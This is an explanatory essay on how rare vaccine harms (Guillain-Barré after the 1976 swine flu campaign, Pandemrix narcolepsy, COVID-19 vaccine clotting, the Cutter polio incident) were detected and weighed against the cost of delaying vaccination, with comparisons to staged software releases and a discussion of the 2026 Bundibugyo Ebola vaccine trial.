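In 1976, the United States began a national vaccination campaign because officials feared a swine influenza pandemic. Some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, and a fifth still cannot walk after six months, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*.

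Doctors reported 1,098 cases between 1 October 1976 and 21 January 1977, 532 of them in people who had recently received the vaccine. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, a review, gives the risk for vaccinated people as 9.5 times that for others, which implies that the vaccine caused about 476 of the 532 cases. Over 45 million people received the vaccine, according to another review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, so about one recipient in 95,000 was harmed. The risk did not differ between manufacturers or production lots, which makes a manufacturing fault unlikely.

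The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so epidemiologists had to decide whether cases had really increased or doctors were just looking harder. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* reports that leading specialists debated this before most agreed that the increase was real. By December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and there was no sign that swine influenza was spreading. Officials stopped the campaign that month, about ten weeks after it began.

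Ten extra cases per million recipients, with 3% to 10% of patients dying, amount to at most about one death per million recipients. Even a mild epidemic could have killed more people than that, so this risk would have been a poor reason to stop vaccinating if the virus had been spreading. Without an epidemic, stopping lost very little protection. Officials couldn't be certain in December that no epidemic was coming, but they could store the remaining vaccine and restart if one began.

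**Pandemrix and narcolepsy.** Over 30 million people received Pandemrix, the main vaccine in Europe during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It contained the adjuvant AS03, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Some recipients, mostly children and adolescents, later developed narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes extreme daytime sleepiness. The risk was about one case per 18,400 doses among young people and one per 181,000 among adults, according to *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines*.

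A trial of 55,000 young people would have had a good chance of including a case of this harm, but only if it lasted long enough. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports that, in a Finnish study, nearly all the affected children had developed symptoms within six months. If half had developed them within 84 days, the length of follow-up in Guinea, a trial of that length would have needed 110,000 young recipients for the same chance of including a case. Even with full follow-up, a trial in adults would have had to be about ten times as large as one in children.

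There was little evidence of any kind on the finished product. *AS03- and MF59-Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccines in Children* notes that safety data were limited before distribution, although earlier trials of the adjuvant had given acceptable results. Trials of related products would not have settled whether it was safe either. *Risk of Narcolepsy Associated with Inactivated Adjuvanted (AS03) A/H1N1 (2009) Pandemic Influenza* reports that a similar vaccine with the same adjuvant, made in Quebec, caused only about one case of narcolepsy per million doses, and describes the evidence for even that link as weak. The excess in five European countries ranged from 18 per million in England to 90 in Norway, and nobody has fully explained these differences.

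Britain began using Pandemrix in October 2009. A Finnish doctor suspected a link to narcolepsy in December, and neurologists in Finland discussed it in February, but the warning became public only in August 2010. *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* points out that the European campaigns were long over by then, so halting vaccination could not have prevented most of the cases. Britain used Pandemrix again the following winter because it was short of seasonal vaccine.

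**Clotting after COVID-19 vaccines.** The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines use a modified adenovirus to carry genetic instructions into cells. A very small number of recipients developed dangerous blood clots together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. *Coagulopathies after Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 May Be Derived from a Combined Effect* reports that one of the first studies described patients whose symptoms began seven to ten days after their first AstraZeneca dose. Almost any trial would last long enough for such symptoms to appear, so the trials missed this harm because they had too few participants.

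By September 2021, Britain had recorded 416 cases of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after the AstraZeneca vaccine. *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19* gives rates of 14.9 per million first doses and 1.9 per million second doses, and 17% of the patients died. In the United States, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths among more than 17 million people. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* states that South African doctors reported only two cases, both mild, among over 9.5 million people who received the same vaccine. Either the risk differs greatly between populations or many South African cases went unrecorded.

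*Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers* reports that several regulators recommended temporarily suspending the vaccine in April 2021. That was about four months after the first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials. The clots were detected faster than narcolepsy had been, probably because they came soon after the dose, were severe and looked unusual.

### The Cutter vaccine and the limits of testing a sample

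Some batches of the polio vaccine that Cutter Laboratories sold in April 1955 contained live virus, although the vaccine was supposed to contain only killed virus. The harm appeared fairly soon and was not very rare. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that about 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days, and that roughly 120,000 of the doses were contaminated. It attributes 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths to the outbreak. Some of the victims had never been vaccinated, because recipients passed the virus to their families and neighbours.

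The batches in the Cutter incident had passed the mandatory safety tests, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book on the case, lists among the causes that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus. When a process is not fully understood, a good result from one batch is weak evidence that the next is safe. Even a perfect trial of the vaccine's design could not have revealed a fault that arose later in the factory. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it relied on tests of earlier rules.

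A short first stage would probably have caught the fault. Paralysis developed four to ten days after vaccination, so almost all the children had received their dose before doctors could recognise a pattern. About one in every 2,400 recipients had a severe case. If doctors had first vaccinated 10,000 children from a mixture of all the batches and then waited ten days, they would have had about a 98% chance of seeing at least one case. The mixture would have been necessary because a first stage supplied from a single sound batch would not have revealed the fault.

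A ten-day delay would have done little harm at that time of year. Idaho usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June, so the delay would have led to roughly one extra case there, even if the vaccine were fully effective. In 1955 Idaho had 88 cases in those months, 84 of them linked to the vaccine.

### How surveillance finds a rare harm

Once millions of people have received a vaccine, investigators have a large enough sample, but they still have to find the cases and compare them with a fair baseline.

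During the 2009 influenza vaccination campaign, New York State asked a network of neurologists and hospital units to report Guillain-Barré cases and also searched hospital discharge records. Giambrone, Zansky and colleagues (2013), in *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Surveillance during National Influenza Vaccination Campaign, New York, USA, 2009*, counted 140 confirmed or probable cases outside New York City. Both methods found 81 of these cases, the network alone found ten, and the records alone found 49, so the network missed about a third.

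The overlap also allows an estimate of the cases that neither method found. If the two methods work independently, the number missed by both is the product of the two unshared counts divided by the shared count:

10 × 49 / 81 ≈ 6

If both methods tend to miss the same patients, such as those with mild symptoms, the true number is higher than the formula's estimate. A software vendor could apply the same formula to crash reports and customer complaints.

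Publicity can also distort the comparison, because parents and doctors who hear of a suspected link are more likely to seek a diagnosis for a vaccinated child. In *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase*, Finnish researchers therefore ended their main analysis on 15 August 2010, the day before media coverage began. They counted 9.0 cases per 100,000 person-years among vaccinated children and 0.7 among unvaccinated children, a ratio of 12.7 with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 30.8. The interval is wide because only seven of the 53 cases were in unvaccinated children.

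For COVID-19, people who had received a different vaccine could serve as the control group. Britain recorded 17 similar clotting events after 40 million Pfizer doses, or about 0.4 per million. The rate across all AstraZeneca doses was 8.5 per million, about 20 times as high. But the groups that received the two vaccines were not identical, so a simple ratio may mislead. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* describes a more careful comparison based on health records from six countries. The study matched 1.3 million AstraZeneca recipients in Germany and Britain with 2.1 million similar Pfizer recipients. The researchers also checked for bias by comparing outcomes that neither vaccine should affect.

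These methods need good medical records. *Understanding thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* reports that European regulators called for better surveillance in low- and middle-income countries after a workshop on clotting. Where few hospitals can diagnose a rare disorder, the absence of reports is weak evidence that a vaccine is safe.

### Estimates of the deaths caused by waiting

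Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. That averages about 39,000 a day, but a one-day delay would not necessarily have led to that many more deaths, since the number depends on how fast the virus was spreading at the time.

Models of particular places give a better idea of how many deaths a delay causes. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimates that starting vaccination 30 days earlier in Rio de Janeiro could have prevented 31,657 deaths (range 25,801 to 35,117). Starting ten days earlier and vaccinating 25% faster could have prevented about 15,100. For Brazil as a whole, *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimates that vaccination saved 58,000 people over 60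 in the first seven months, and that an earlier start could have saved another 47,000.

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Rio has less than a tenth of Brazil's population, yet its figure is two thirds of the national one. Part of the gap arises because the Rio model simulates the spread of infection, while the national estimate covers only direct protection of older people. The assumed starting dates may also differ. Both models support the claim that a month's delay during a severe epidemic can kill thousands of people, but neither gives a reliable estimate of deaths per day of delay.

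A delay does much less harm where the disease is rare. *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns* estimates that even an impossibly fast campaign, with everyone in Australia fully vaccinated by the end of July 2021, would have prevented only about 440 deaths, or 13% of the total. Leaving waning immunity out of the model raises the estimate to 930.

None of these studies measured the effect of pausing vaccination for safety, but they show what a regulator must weigh against the risk of clotting. Supporters of a pause could argue that it gave doctors time to learn to recognise and treat the clots, and that other vaccines were available. Opponents could point to the people who would catch COVID-19 in the meantime. At 14.9 cases per million and a death rate of 17%, clotting killed about 2.5 people per million first doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. If a ten-day pause meant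 that everyone waiting received a safer vaccine ten days later, it would save lives only if the delay caused fewer than 0.25 deaths per million people a day, or 15 a day in a country of 60 million. The threshold should also vary with age, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to older people. If those waiting eventually received the same vaccine, the pause would mostly postpone the clots.

### The choice in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

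Health authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo face the same choice with much less evidence. The outbreak declared there in May 2026 is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that Ervebo protects against, and no vaccine is approved for it. By 9 August there had been 4,402 confirmed cases and 2,013 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Can a Vaccine Built for One Ebola Virus Stop Another* (2026). The Tumaini trial gave its first doses of Ervebo on 23 October. By then the country had confirmed more than 9,500 cases and 4,600 deaths, as UA.News' *DR Congo begins Bundibugyo virus vaccine trials* reports.

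Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity taking part in the trial, wants many more people to receive Ervebo now. It argues in Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option* (2026) that Ervebo is the only Ebola vaccine available at scale, that field observations are encouraging, and that specific vaccines are unlikely to be ready soon. Between late October and the end of November, about 35 people a day died. If wider use of Ervebo could prevent a fifth of those deaths, each month of waiting would lead to about 210 preventable deaths.

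Nobody yet knows whether Ervebo protects people against this virus. The evidence that it does comes mainly from laboratories and animals, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). If it does not work, people who believe they are protected may take more risks. Widespread use could also make it harder to tell how well the newer vaccines work. The World Health Organization expects results from the trial in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*. A reasonable compromise would be to offer Ervebo at once to health workers outside the trial and leave the comparisons among patients' contacts intact.

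A vaccine designed for the Bundibugyo virus joined the trial on 30 November. The Serum Institute of India had stockpiled about 620,000 doses by July, GDN Online reported, more than four months before efficacy testing began. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) says the vaccine uses the same technology as the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. If it carries the same clotting risk, 620,000 first doses would cause about nine clotting cases and one or two deaths. Tumaini would need some 200,000 recipients for a good chance of detecting even one case.

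The risk of clotting is a weak reason to withhold the vaccine from patients' contacts. In the Guinea trial, 0.9% of the people listed in the rings caught Ebola, and about half of the confirmed patients in the present outbreak have died. At those rates, about 4,400 of every million contacts would die of Ebola, compared with 2.5 from clotting. A vaccine that prevented one in 1,000 of those Ebola deaths would therefore do more good than harm. Doctors also know from the COVID-19 vaccines what signs of clotting to look for and when they are likely to appear.

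### Where the comparison with software fails

A small canary group can find more problems in software than vaccine trials would suggest, because identical machines tend to fail together. People differ in age, genes and medical history, so a vaccine that has passed early trials is likely to seriously harm only a few of them. A single test machine could have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty rule, while a vaccine trial of 20,000 people had only a 7% chance of including one clotting case from the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

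The same uniformity makes an unstaged software release more dangerous. The 1976 vaccine harmed about one recipient in 95,000 and took weeks to reach 40 million people. CrowdStrike's rule crashed millions of machines in little more than an hour. Evidence that rapid vaccination saved many lives therefore does little to justify sending a software update to every machine at once. It is more relevant to the later stages of a release, when the remaining faults are likely to be mostly rare ones.

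Engineers can also monitor machines far more closely than trial staff can monitor people. In Guinea, staff saw each vaccine recipient six times in 84 days, whereas a sensor can report every few seconds. But continuous monitoring doesn't make a slow harm appear any sooner. Engineers can expose a slow memory leak earlier by running a replica under heavier traffic, but nobody can speed up six months of immune reactions in a child.

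Copies of a program are exact, which removes one of the problems behind the Cutter disaster. Vaccine makers can test only a sample of each batch, because testing uses up the dose. A software vendor can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that it sends customers the same file it tested. It loses this advantage if it ships untested data, as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare did.

A vaccination cannot be undone, so stopping a campaign protects only people who have not yet been vaccinated. Narcolepsy can last for life, whereas most of the machines that CrowdStrike crashed were working again within ten days. A health gate for vaccines should therefore trigger at fewer cases than one for most software.

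Researchers monitoring vaccine safety still had a control group months after vaccination began, because a quarter of Finnish children had not received Pandemrix and millions of Britons had received Pfizer's vaccine instead of AstraZeneca's. A software vendor loses its control group once a countermeasure reaches every machine, and can then compare the machines only with how they ran before. The vendor could keep a control group by protecting a small share of machines in another way, such as by leaving a temporary filter in place instead of installing the permanent patch.
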